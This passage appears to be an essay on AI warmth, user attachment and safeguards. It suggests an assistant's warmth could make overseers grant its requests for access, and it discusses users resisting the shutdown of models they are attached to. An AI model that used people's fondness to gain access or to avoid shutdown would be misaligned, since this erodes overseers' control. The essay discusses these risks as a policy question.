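People like AI partly for its warmth, and some lonely people may get real comfort from a chatbot. A company that made all its assistants cold would take this away from all its users, including the many who have no authority over an AI and never get important requests from one. The coldness might also make some overseers hostile to good requests.

An option that sacrifices less is to restrict the AI's warmth only when it asks for something. The manager's assistant could still ask about her son, but it would send requests for access to the accountant on a plain form. The manager could still become dependent on the assistant, but her fondness would have less effect on what it can do.

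Some people are already attached to AI models, and losing one abruptly can hurt them, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. China's rules require providers to give advance notice, if they can, before they close a companion service. Notice gives users time to say goodbye, save their conversations and try an alternative. It also gives them time to campaign against the closure, which may be acceptable when a company is retiring a harmless old model. If a model is dangerous, the company should switch it off first and help its users afterwards.
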